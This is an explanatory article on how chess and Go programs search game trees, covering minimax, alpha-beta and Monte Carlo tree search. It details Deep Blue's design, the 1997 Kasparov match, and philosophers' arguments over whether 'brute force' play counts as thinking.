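# "Brute force" and "mere search": how game-playing AI was dismissed from Deep Blue to AlphaGo

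## What does "brute force" mean in chess and Go programs?

In computer chess and computer Go, "brute force" means choosing moves by calculating a very large number of possible continuations. Programmers use it as a technical term and critics use it as a put-down, and both uses have centered on two machines, Deep Blue and AlphaGo. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go, the East Asian game in which two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to enclose territory. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players alive, 4–1 in March 2016.

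Many commentators attributed Deep Blue's 1997 win to calculation without understanding, and said calculation would fail at Go. Whether that was fair depends on how Deep Blue and AlphaGo chose their moves. Both relied on a few ideas, most of which are older than either program.

### Looking ahead in a game tree

A game tree shows the current position as a point, with a line to each position that one legal move can produce, then more lines from each of those, and so on. One move by one player is a ply, so White's move and Black's reply make two ply. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, traces the word to Arthur Samuel, who wrote an early checkers program. The average number of legal moves in a position is the branching factor. According to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo,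 chess has a branching factor of about 35 and games last about 80 ply, while Go has a branching factor of about 250 and games last about 150 ply.

A program that followed every branch to the end of the game would never make a mistake. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) explained why no machine can do this. He estimated about 1,000 possibilities for each pair of moves and 40 pairs to a game, which gives 10^120 continuations. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

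So the program has to stop somewhere and estimate. The evaluation function is the rule that scores a position without searching further. Shannon's illustrative version counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, takes off half a point for each weakness such as a doubled pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and then subtracts the same sum for the other side. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, plus one more doubled pawn and four more legal moves than Black, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = +1.9 in White's favour. (The half and the tenth were, by his own account, rough guesses.)

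Minimax is the procedure that turns such scores into a choice of move. It assumes that White will always steer towards high scores and Black towards low ones. Marsland has a three-ply tree small enough to do by hand, in which each player always has just two moves. Here it is with White to play:

| White's move | Black's reply | Scores after White's next move |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5 or 4 |
| A | A2 | 6 or 1 |
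| B | B1 | 9 or 7 |
| B | B2 | 3 or 2 |

The calculation works backwards from the scores. White, moving last, would take the better of each pair: 5 after A1, 6 after A2, 9 after B1, and 3 after B2. Black, moving before that, would answer A with A1 (5 is lower than 6) and B with B2 (3 is lower than 9). White therefore plays A, which is worth 5, rather than B, which is worth 3. The highest score in the table, 9, is reachable only through B, and Black would prevent it by playing B2.

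### What alpha-beta saves

A program can find this out without reading all eight scores. Working down the table, it reads 5 and 4, so A1 is worth 5. It then reads a 6 for A2. White can get at least 6 after A2, so Black will never play it, because A1 holds White to 5. The program skips the remaining score in that row because it cannot change the result. This method is called alpha-beta. The program keeps track of the best score White can already be sure of (alpha) and the lowest score to which Black can already hold White (beta), and drops a branch once it falls outside that range. The move it picks has the same value as the one plain minimax would pick.

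If alpha-beta goes down the table in order, it reads seven of the eight scores, skipping only one. If it looks at B2 before B1, it reads only five. The scores under B2 are 3 and 2, so B is worth at most 3. A is already worth 5, so the program drops B without reading the 9 or the 7. Alpha-beta skips more scores when it looks at good moves first, and much of the work in chess programming has gone into guessing which moves are good.

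Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that, with b moves in every position and a depth of d ply, alpha-beta pruning examines at best b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1 final positions. When d is odd, one exponent rounds up and the other down. For the little tree, with b = 2 and d = 3, that makes 4 + 2 − 1 = 5, the count just reached. For even depths the total is about 2 × b^(d/2), compared with b^d for plain minimax, so a program with perfect move ordering can look roughly twice as far ahead for the same work.

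Here is what the formula gives for a 12-ply search at 126 million positions a second, about the average speed of Deep Blue in the 1997 match:

| 12-ply search | Chess (b = 35) | Go (b = 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Final positions, plain minimax | 3.4 × 10^18 | 6.0 × 10^28 |
| Time | about 850 years | about 15 trillion years |
| Final positions, alpha-beta at its best | 3.7 billion | 490 trillion |
| Time | about 29 seconds | about 45 days |

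The best case is an idealisation. It assumes that a program always examines the best move first, which would require already knowing the answer, and that every position offers the same number of moves. Still, actual programs come close. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, collected published measurements for four chess programs, whose searches were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size. Chess can also take less work than the formula predicts, because different orders of the same moves often reach the same position, and a program that stores its results need not search it again. In their tests, this reduced the minimal chess tree at nine ply by a factor of four. Since imperfect move ordering makes the search larger and stored results make it smaller, half a minute is a fair estimate for chess only to an order of magnitude.

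The 45-day figure is a little misleading because it makes Go look hopeless. With three minutes a move, a usual allowance in tournament chess, the same machine could by the same formula search 12 ply in chess and 8 in Go. Hitech, a strong chess machine of the 1980s, searched to 8 ply in the measurements of Plaat and colleagues. But a Go program would have trouble scoring the positions it reached. Counting the pieces gives a usable score in chess, whereas strong Go players seldom capture stones, and the point of a move may only show many moves later. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) therefore lists the lack of any reliable way to score an unfinished position, along with the width and depth of the tree, as reasons for Go's difficulty. Backgammon also suggests that scoring matters. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) puts backgammon's branching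 factor at about 250 too, yet TD-Gammon, a program with a learned evaluation function, reached world-class play in 1992.

### Full-width and selective search

The technical meaning of "brute force" goes back to Shannon's division of chess programs into two types. A type A program examines every legal move down to a fixed depth, which is full-width search. A type B program searches selectively, looking deeply at some moves and little or not at all at others.

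Shannon thought type A was unpromising. Looking three moves ahead for each side produces about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at one position per microsecond. A fixed depth can also stop the calculation in the middle of an exchange. If the last move examined is White taking a queen, the evaluation function will score the position as if White were a queen ahead, even though Black is about to take one back. Shannon's selective program would follow each line until the captures and checks were over, and would use a second rule to screen moves, favouring forceful ones. He modelled it on human players, citing an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud. One master went through sixteen lines of play and 44 positions in all while choosing a move.

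At first, full-width and selective programs performed about equally well. The UC Irvine course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) describe a full-width program at Los Alamos that took 12 minutes to search four ply on a reduced 6 × 6 board, and a selective one on an IBM 704 that took 8 minutes to search four ply of real chess, though the IBM 704 was faster, so the comparison proves little. Alpha-beta then gave full-width search the advantage. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*, alpha-beta and its refinements made full-width search very successful from the 1970s on. Shannon had foreseen the problem with selective search, which is that a program that rejects moves on first impressions will sometimes reject the winning one, such as a sacrifice. Marsland judged most selective methods unreliable and advised against them.

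He also observed that no chess program of his day was purely one type or the other. The programs searched the first few ply full-width, then searched selectively, and finished with a search of captures and other forcing moves. So even in chess the two types are better thought of as ends of a scale.

### Rollouts and Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs eventually worked around the missing evaluation function by using rollouts. A rollout is a fast simulated game, played from some position to the end with random or nearly random moves. A single rollout is almost useless for judging the position, but the average result of thousands gives a rough idea of who is winning. The program only has to score finished games, which it can do by applying the rules.

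In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined rollouts with a growing game tree and named the result Monte Carlo tree search. Browne and colleagues break it into four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

1. Starting from the present position, go down the tree built so far, choosing at each point the move that most deserves another look.
2. Add a new position at the bottom.
3. Play a rollout from there.
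4. Carry the result back up, updating the average score and the number of visits of every move on the path.

The program then plays the move with the best record, often simply the one it has visited most. The result depends almost entirely on the choice in step 1. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, also in 2006, proposed a rule that adds a bonus to each move's average result, and the bonus is larger the less the move has been tried. In one standard setting the sum is: average result + 2 × √(ln N / n), where N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of times the program has tried that move. Say a position has had 110 visits, and one move has won 60 of 100 simulations and another 5 of 10. Their sums are 0.60 + 0.43 = 1.03 and 0.50 + 1.37 = 1.87, so the next simulation goes to the move with the worse average, because ten trials are too few to rule it out. As visits accumulate,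 the bonus shrinks and moves that keep losing get fewer simulations. The tree therefore grows deeper along moves that have gone well than it does elsewhere.

Two scales measure the strength of Go programs. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Go players also hold ranks, which rise from kyu grades for learners to amateur dan grades and then professional dan grades, up to nine. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur dan with about 230 Elo points. Pachi, the strongest open-source program they tested, ran 100,000 simulations a move and ranked at 2 amateur dan, the level of a good club player but far below a professional. AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions.

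### A strict sense and a loose one

Strictly, "brute force" means full-width search. It refers to how a program chooses which moves to examine, regardless of how fast its hardware is. Monte Carlo tree search is not brute force in this sense. It may try every move once or twice near the top of the tree, but it searches some moves far more than others and leaves most of the tree unexplored.

Loosely, "brute force" means any heavy computation, and this sense is as old as the strict one. Shannon used it in 1950, when he worried that even his selective type B program would seem to rely too much on "brute force" where a master would recognise a familiar kind of position. Plaat likewise accepts the label for Deep Blue because it made 200 million evaluations a second. By that standard, AlphaGo and almost any other strong program also use brute force. The loose sense has no threshold for how much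 computation counts, and it marks a difference of degree from human players, since De Groot's master also searched a tree, though a very small one.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who said in 1997 that Deep Blue was "only brute force" were usually saying more than one thing.

"Brute force" can be a claim about method, that the program wins by searching fast. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 article in the computer magazine *BYTE*, makes this claim by tracing how Deep Blue's builders had exploited speed from the start. Anyone can check such a claim against the machine's design.

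The claim that Deep Blue only searches and therefore does not think goes further. It depends on what thinking is, so counting positions cannot settle it. Before any such machine existed, Shannon wrote that skilful play by a computer would force people either to admit the possibility of mechanized thinking or to restrict their concept of thinking further.

The claim about the future is that machines that win this way will not soon do harder things, with Go as the usual example. Events can refute this claim because it implies a timeframe. When AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Silver and colleagues described the feat as one previously thought to be at least a decade away.

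The Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha Beta* quotes a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, that "the ideas that work for chess are inadequate for go." He was right about alpha-beta with a hand-written evaluation function; Go programs of that design never got past amateur level. But his remark is about the methods that worked for chess, and it gives no reason to expect that better ideas for Go would be slow to arrive.

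## How did Deep Blue work, and was it brute force?

Deep Blue came at the end of a line of machines that won by searching faster. The first people to predict a computer champion had expected a different sort of program. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, made the best-known prediction in a 1957 talk to operations researchers. He said that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

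Simon was working on chess himself, with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw. According to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, their program, NSS, was the first designed to imitate human grandmasters, and it took more than an hour per move. It was a selective program, Shannon's type B.

Simon was right that a computer would beat the world chess champion, but his date was off by thirty years and he was wrong about the method. He later told the *New York Times* that he had not understood that brute force, rather than selectivity, would bring computers level with people. McCarty (1997) passed the remark on to an academic mailing list in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*. Simon still defended his forecasts in an email exchange after the match, calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and saying he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed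 for your prediction about chess*).

### How full-width search took over

*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) dates the decline of selective (type B) programs to the early 1970s, when Chess 4.0, which used minimax and alpha-beta, won at the computer chess championships of the Association for Computing Machinery. After that, programmers almost completely abandoned type B. Full-width search was easy to write and hard to break, and it played better on every new computer without needing new ideas. Ensmenger calls this improvement linear, but that overstates it, since each extra ply multiplies the work. Newell, Shaw and Simon were among the several inventors of alpha-beta, which made their rivals' full-width search practical.

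The next step was to build hardware specifically for chess. *The Last Human Champion?* (Chabris) recounts that Belle, a Bell Laboratories machine with custom circuits, became the first computer to reach master strength in 1983. Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, designed a single chip that generated chess moves. Hsu (1999) recalls that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. In 1988, his team's Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. It held a rating above 2650 on the US scale over 25 consecutive games. IBM then hired the core of the team.

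Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, the designers' own account of the machine, list its ancestors:

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions per second | Groups of features in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
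| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

Speed rose about a hundredfold between Deep Thought and the machine that beat Kasparov, but the evaluation function also grew from 4 groups of features to 38, as the last column shows. The designers chose to expand it, which suggests that speed alone doesn't explain the improvement.

They did this because fast machines kept losing to people who had worked out their weaknesses. Hsu gives the example of David Levy, an international master who played four games in 1984 against Cray Blitz, a program running on a Cray supercomputer. Levy and the program were about equally strong, but he won 4–0 by steering for positions that computers of the time misjudged. Kasparov did something similar in the first Deep Blue match, in February 1996. He lost the first game, was level at 2–2 after four, and won the last two. Hsu commented on these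 matches that speed alone was apparently not enough.

Whether AI researchers learned much from chess is a separate dispute. Ensmenger argues that the brute-force techniques that won tournaments drew researchers away from more general ideas and produced little theory. But Jonathan Schaeffer, a leading game programmer, had counted the power of brute-force search among the field's important contributions to AI in *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a set of conference papers on the state of computer chess. The two views are compatible, since it was a discovery that simple search could play so well, even if it explained nothing about how grandmasters choose moves.

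### The 1997 machine

Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each controlling 16 chess chips, for 480 chips in all. Each chip could generate moves, search a few ply ahead and score the results. It processed 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

Hsu describes how the machine divided up a 12-ply search. One processor, the master, searched the first four ply in software, which produced about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched those positions for another four ply, which produced about a million. The chips searched the last four ply and followed captures and other forcing moves beyond that. A thousandfold increase over four ply is a factor of between 5 and 6 per ply, close to alpha-beta's best case for chess, the square root of 35 (about 5.9).

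Deep Blue's chips ran a fast, simple search built into the silicon, while its software ran a slower one that the team could make as elaborate as they liked. The software search handled less than one percent of the positions, but it controlled about two thirds of the search depth, and so most of the decisions about where to look further.

Newspapers usually gave Deep Blue's speed as 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues report that it came close to this in quiet positions and averaged about 100 million in tactical ones, where long sequences of forcing moves exist. Over all searches longer than a minute in the 1997 match, the average was 126 million, and the highest sustained speed was 330 million. The 480 chips together could in theory have examined about a billion positions a second. Deep Blue wasted much of that capacity because it is hard to keep hundreds of chips busy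 on one tree when nobody knows in advance how large each branch will be. From indirect evidence, the designers estimated that the full system was about 8 percent efficient in tactical positions and 12 percent in quiet ones, equivalent to about 40 to 60 chips with no such losses.

Deep Blue's three-minute searches reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 ply, according to a line fitted to the match timings. The designers thought of this part of the search as insurance. The machine would always examine all sequences of moves to a reasonable minimum depth, so that it would not fall for simple traps.

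### How a search extension works

The designers also wanted the search to go much deeper on some lines than on others, partly because Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated further ahead than the machine. When most of the moves in a line are forced, a strong human player can follow it beyond the reach of any full-width search, however fast the computer. Kasparov was known for complicated attacks that contain such lines.

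Deep Blue extended its search along forcing lines. The basic case is a threat with only one good answer. For example, if White gives six checks in a row and Black has one sensible reply to each, twelve ply have gone by, but hardly anything has been decided. A search that stops there may miss checkmate on the next move.

Ideally, the program would search two ply deeper for each such pair, but the search would then grow so fast that it would effectively never end. Deep Blue therefore kept a separate credit total for each player. A forced move earned its side some credit, in steps of a quarter of a ply, and the program searched deeper only when the credit passed a threshold of 2.

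Suppose each forced move in a line earns White 0.75 ply of credit. After two of them White has 1.5, which is not enough to extend the search. The third brings the total to 2.25, so the program searches this line one ply deeper than planned and reduces White's credit to 1.25. It also takes one ply of credit from Black, or as much as Black has. If the total had been 3.25, the program would have searched two ply deeper.

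The threshold is there because a single forced reply is common and usually means little, while several in a row are often significant. The two sides have separate accounts because both may be making forced moves on the line where each plays its best moves, and adding their credit together would extend that line again and again.

Before awarding credit, the program had to determine that a move was forced. It did this mainly by searching the alternatives to a smaller depth and checking whether one move scored much better than the rest. If two or three moves were good, the credit was smaller. A player with only one legal move, usually an escape from check, could earn a full two ply. The program also looked for threats by letting one side pass and checking whether it then lost quickly.

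Campbell and colleagues found that the selective search typically reduced the depth of the full-width search by two ply. Each extra ply multiplies the work by 5 or 6, so two more ply take 25 to 36 times as much. A plain 12-ply search would therefore have taken only a small part of the three minutes. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that Deep Blue spent most of its time following selected lines and working out which lines to select. The designers similarly described their approach as using the machine's raw searching power to make a more selective search possible.

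In two test positions from the match, a 12-ply search on a smaller version of the machine followed some lines to somewhere between 29 and 40 ply. Hsu gives about 40 ply for forcing lines in the match itself.

### What the evaluation function knew

Deep Blue scored a position by adding up the values of the features it found there. Its chips could recognise about 8,000 features, up from around 6,400 in 1996, but this total counts each table entry as a separate feature. One table of 1,024 entries just gives the value of each kind of piece on each square. Another 384 entries deal with rooks on files (the board's eight columns).

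The rook tables are the only ones that Campbell and colleagues describe in full. For each file, the chip checked five things:

- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (2 possibilities);
- what blocked the rook's path or protected that pawn (4);
- whether the rook's own side had a pawn there (2);
- how many of that side's rooks stood on the file in front of its own pawns (0, 1 or 2);
- how close the file was to the centre (4).

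These multiply to 192 combinations for each colour, each with its own value. A rook on a file next to the enemy king also added to a separate king safety score, by an amount that depended on whether the two kings had castled on the same side. The chip then scaled the king safety score by the number and value of the pieces left, down to nearly zero in endgames, when there is little left to attack with.

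Deep Blue's chip had a special rule for rooks behind their own pawns. Normally a pawn blocks the rook behind it, and the rook gets little credit for the file. But if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, it might soon leave the file, so the chip gave the rook about half the credit it would get for an open file. Shannon's illustrative evaluation function had no rule this detailed. Hsu thought Deep Blue's whole evaluation function was probably more complicated than any other in the computer chess literature.

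Because Deep Blue's evaluation was built into hardware, it took the same time however many features the team used. In an ordinary program, each new feature makes the evaluation slower and the search shallower, so a useful feature can make the program play worse. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do what the chip did for a single position. Much of Deep Blue's computing power therefore went into examining each position closely, which the figure of "200 million positions a second" does not measure.

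The team could not add features once the manufacturer had made the chips. They could still change how much each feature counted, and they did so between games during the 1997 match.

People set most of these weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters, chiefly Joel Benjamin. Two automatic tools helped. One looked for features in the 1996 evaluation whose exact weights seemed to make little difference, on the theory that such features needed more context to be useful. The team then rewrote several of them, including the one for rooks on files. The other tool used comparison training, a method of learning from expert preferences that was developed by Gerald Tesauro, who had also written TD-Gammon. The team used it to check the weights for pawns that shelter a king, found that the hand-set values were consistently too low, and raised them before the rematch. Campbell and colleagues cite some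 evidence that this improved the machine's play.

Early in 1997, a hardware fault let Hsu's team roughly test their chip's chess knowledge without its speed advantage. They had a single new chip running at 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the quickest commercial chess program on a personal computer. It played two of the best commercial programs and won all ten games. Hsu calculated with about 95 percent confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 Elo points stronger. This is good evidence that the chip's strength didn't come from speed alone. But the chip also searched differently from its opponents, so its evaluation of positions may not deserve all the credit. Hsu also warned against reading much into results between machines. His chips repeatedly exploited serious weaknesses in the commercial programs, so the wins were little evidence of how well the chips would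 play against Kasparov.

### Opening books and old games

Deep Blue could take its first moves from an opening book instead of calculating them. Benjamin and three other grandmasters built the book by hand, with about 4,000 positions, and the machine checked every position in overnight runs. They chose openings that led to positions it handled well. None of the openings they prepared specifically for Kasparov came up in the match.

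The book was small because the team had a second source, the extended book, which summarised 700,000 grandmaster games. Before searching a position that occurred in those games, Deep Blue gave a bonus to each move that grandmasters had played there. The bonus depended on how often and how recently they had played the move, how strong the players were, how well the move had turned out and whether commentators had marked it as good or bad. It could be worth as much as half a pawn. Deep Blue could still choose another move if the search rated it better by more than that, but when one move's bonus far exceeded the others', it could play that move without searching.

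For endgames, Deep Blue had databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces, counting pawns and kings, and some with six. They played no critical part against Kasparov, and only the fourth game came close to needing them.

### Game 2 of the rematch

Kasparov won the first game in May 1997. In the second, Deep Blue played White and relied on its two opening books until move 19. It then put both rooks on the a-file, the leftmost one, behind its own pawn. That pawn could capture a black pawn at any time, so the special rule for rooks applied. Campbell and colleagues say the rule was critical in this game.

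On move 36, Deep Blue could have brought its queen forward and won two pawns, but Kasparov, playing Black, would then have had strong counterplay by advancing a pawn in the centre. Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns instead. On the next move it again passed up a chance to win material and placed its bishop directly in front of the central pawn that Kasparov needed to advance. This left Kasparov with no good plan, and he resigned on move 45.

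Kasparov expected a computer to take the pawns. He and many others thought the bishop move was too sophisticated for a machine, and he accused IBM of cheating by having a grandmaster step in.

A simpler explanation is the machine's design. The designers used the position just before that bishop move as one of their two test positions. On the smaller version of Deep Blue, a 12-ply search there followed some lines to between 29 and 39 ply. A search that deep can find that winning a pawn leads to trouble, and Deep Blue also gave a high value to rooks on a file that was about to open. Campbell and colleagues do not print the scores behind the choice, so their figures cannot prove that the machine found the move unaided, but they do show that it could search past the first capture without human help.

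The end of the game is also evidence, though weak, that no grandmaster was secretly checking Deep Blue's moves. When Kasparov resigned, he could have forced a draw by giving check repeatedly, because Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square a move earlier. He learned this from friends the next morning. A grandmaster might well have prevented the mistake, but Kasparov himself missed the draw.

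Kasparov made a similar assumption in the sixth and deciding game. He chose a dubious opening whose well-known refutation is a knight sacrifice, reasoning that a computer would not give up a knight without a concrete gain. Deep Blue sacrificed the knight on move 8, and Kasparov resigned on move 19. A program with a library of grandmaster games can play such a sacrifice without calculating what it will bring. In 2016, after reviewing the match for a book, Kasparov said he respected the Deep Blue team more and thought less of both his own play and the machine's.

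### Does the label fit?

Deep Blue was clearly brute force in the loose sense. In the strict sense, it was brute force down to about 12 ply and selective beyond that. Even the full-width part had exceptions. Deep Blue abandoned a line if the player could have reached the same position by choosing a different move earlier, and Hsu mentions that the 1997 chip could discard irrelevant moves in the last few ply.

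Critics cared more about whether speed won the match. The designers' work between the two matches suggests that they did not think the machine lacked speed. Benjamin had told Chabris in 1996 that they had only begun to teach the machine chess and that it still did not play very well. Campbell and colleagues write that they considered its searching ability acceptable after the first match and spent the vast majority of their time on the new evaluation function. Joe Hoane, who wrote much of the software, had thought they might make the machine up to five times faster. Its speed roughly doubled, mostly because of more and better chips, and the team hardly changed the code that divided the search among them.

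*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two opposite readings of the result. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who had commented on the games, thought the machine had shown that "brute calculating ability" could match a person's mental faculties. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge. They estimated that, after alpha-beta pruning and other savings, Deep Blue had four or five moves to consider at each ply, so doubling its speed would add log 2 / log 4.5 ply, or a little under half a ply. They argued that this could not explain the change that Kasparov and the grandmasters watching had noticed in the quality of its play, especially in how it adapted to different kinds of position.

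This is a persuasive account of how the machine improved in a year, and the designers' later paper supports it, though Simon and Munakata were working from the outside and got some details wrong, such as supposing that the opening book held tens of thousands of games. The account does not show that knowledge mattered more than speed overall. Deep Blue was already a hundred times faster than the Deep Thought of 1988. With the same evaluation function at Deep Thought's speed, it might well have lost, but nobody played that match. Campbell and colleagues describe the large search, the selective extensions and the complex evaluation as all critical, and decline to pick one. Deep Blue also won by only one point over six games. Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2875 for the machine, against about 2815 for Kasparov, but added that six games were too few to take the number very seriously.

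IBM's publicity made the machine sound cruder than it was. In a list of frequently asked questions reproduced in McCarty's post, the company said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. It said that earlier programs had tried to mimic human thinking without much success, and that Deep Blue relied more on computational power and "a simpler search and evaluation function". The designers' own papers contradict that claim of simplicity, describing an elaborate selective search and an evaluation function with thousands of features.

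IBM had reasons to play the machine down. Chabris reports that the company feared a backlash if the computer won, and that the developers had carefully avoided associating it with artificial intelligence, which had a mixed reputation at the time. IBM's "no" also depended on defining artificial intelligence as the imitation of human thought, so the answer would have been the same however much chess knowledge the chips held. In the same list of questions, IBM called the machine less intelligent than the stupidest person, and supported this claim about mind mainly with facts about the machine's method.

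By then Simon had settled on a middle position, telling the *New York Times* that Deep Blue combined brute force with selectivity much as people do, but in different proportions. He and Munakata also predicted that, given enough knowledge, recognising familiar patterns would gradually replace speed and brute-force search as the main tool for building strong systems. They thought people could not supply all those patterns by hand, so programs would have to learn them, as Arthur Samuel's checkers program had begun to do in the 1950s. They wanted future chess machines to learn from published games and from their own analysis. In Deep Blue, automatic learning had adjusted little beyond the weights for the pawns in front of the king.

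## Did Deep Blue's method show that it did not think?

IBM called Deep Blue less intelligent than the stupidest person, citing how the machine worked. According to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, Bill Gates argued similarly. But any inference from how a machine works to whether it thinks needs a premise about what thinking requires. Deep Blue's critics relied on several different premises, some of which have little to do with brute force.

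The most quoted remarks predate the match people usually associate them with. In February 1996, Kasparov had just beaten the first version of Deep Blue 4–2 after losing the opening game, and Bruce Weber of the *New York Times* asked several academics what that one loss meant. The Spokesman-Review reprinted his article as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. In it, the philosopher John Searle, the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Herbert Simon disagree about Deep Blue.

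### Searle's calculator and the Chess Room

Searle, who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, called chess mathematically trivial. Unlike in football or war, both players can see everything, so every position has a best move that someone could in principle work out. He was right about the mathematics, but nobody had solved chess, and Deep Blue relied on estimates to choose its moves, as Kasparov did. The existence of a perfect method does not explain how a player without one finds good moves. Go players can also see the whole board, so Go is just as trivial by this standard.

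He also compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, which beats people at arithmetic without anyone thinking it clever. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* makes the same comparison and concludes that arithmetic turned out not to need a mind. This is a good answer to anyone who infers a mind from the result alone, but it does not show that Deep Blue lacked one, because chess might need something that arithmetic does not. Simon and Toshinori Munakata thought it did. In the 1997 viewpoint by Seirawan and colleagues, they sorted machine tasks into three levels of difficulty, with arithmetic at the bottom of the lowest level and grandmaster chess near the top of the middle one, on the grounds that strong play takes sophisticated knowledge and selective search.

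Consciousness mattered most to Searle. He asked Weber whether the computer worried about its next move, or about whether the length of the games bored its wife. His argument is that human intelligence requires consciousness, Deep Blue has none, and so it lacks human intelligence. He defended the second premise three years later in The New York Review of Books, in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

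Searle described a thought experiment he called the Chess Room. A man who cannot play chess sits locked in a room with a rule book. People outside hand him symbols which, unknown to him, represent chess positions. He follows the book and hands back symbols that represent moves. If the book is good enough, he wins, but he still understands nothing about chess. A computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concluded that it does not understand chess either.

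The usual reply is that if anything in the room understands chess, it is the whole system of man, book and symbols, just as Kasparov understands chess although no single neuron in his head knows the rules. Searle's answer, given in the older version of the argument about Chinese, is that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head, and still not understand. This persuades hardly anyone who accepts the first reply. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, attributed the disagreement to a gulf between the intuitions of traditional Western philosophy and the newer sciences of mind.

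Whoever is right, the Chess Room argument does not depend on the program using brute force. The man could follow instructions for examining two hundred million positions or only ten. Searle also applied the argument to neural networks, since a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that they can. He held that even a perfect simulation of a brain would not think, just as a simulated stomach would not digest a pizza. If he is right, Deep Blue did not think, and a program that chose its moves exactly as Kasparov does would not think either.

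### What Hofstadter had expected

Hofstadter was in a more awkward position. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had predicted that any program that could beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and not be just a chess program. It might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He labelled this speculation. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, quoted the passage and said that events had thoroughly disproved it. That was slightly early, since Kasparov had won the match, but Davis expected that a little more speed and tuning would be enough to beat him.

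Hofstadter told Weber that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not. He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, but that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, as people can fly without flapping wings.

Hofstadter was right to drop the claim about general intelligence. Deep Blue could not discuss poetry or anything else, so strong chess evidently does not require general intelligence. Deep Blue's success does not settle so easily whether chess requires thought. Someone who believed that it does could equally have concluded that Deep Blue was thinking, at least about chess. To rule this out, Hofstadter needed an independent reason for saying that search and evaluation are not a kind of thinking.

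The comparison with flight does not give Hofstadter an argument. McDermott (1997) used it in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* to argue the reverse, that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies. Hofstadter compares thinking to flapping, which is one way of getting into the air, while McDermott compares it to flying.

Davis had better evidence that Deep Blue lacked something. It could not answer questions such as whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. It followed the rules but could not reason about them. Davis concluded that it knew astonishingly little about chess. He evidently meant knowledge that a player can state and apply to a new question, which Deep Blue almost entirely lacked despite the thousands of chess features built into its chips.

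He also thought that Kasparov had won the 1996 match because this ability to step back from the game let him find and exploit the machine's weaknesses. Kasparov still lost in 1997, but Davis had accepted that such a defeat was possible and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one who cannot.

Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes a different complaint that Hofstadter made years later. He said that Deep Blue plays very good chess, but that this does not explain how Kasparov understands a chessboard. His complaint is about what scientists learned from the project, and it would hold even if the machine thought in some way of its own.

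### Dreyfus on closed games

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, another Berkeley professor, had been criticising artificial intelligence since the 1960s. He held that experts see what matters in a situation without counting out possibilities. Dreyfus debated the philosopher Daniel Dennett on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer on 12 May 1997, the day after Kasparov lost.

Dreyfus argued that chess is completely cut off from the rest of human life, so rules can describe the whole game and a fast enough computer can run through enough possibilities to find a winning plan. Everyday life has no such list of possibilities. People find some facts relevant and ignore others because they have bodies, goals and feelings, and Dreyfus thought that nobody could write down all of this background as further facts. On this view, winning a closed game by "brute force meaningless calculation" was no sign that computers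 would cope outside it.

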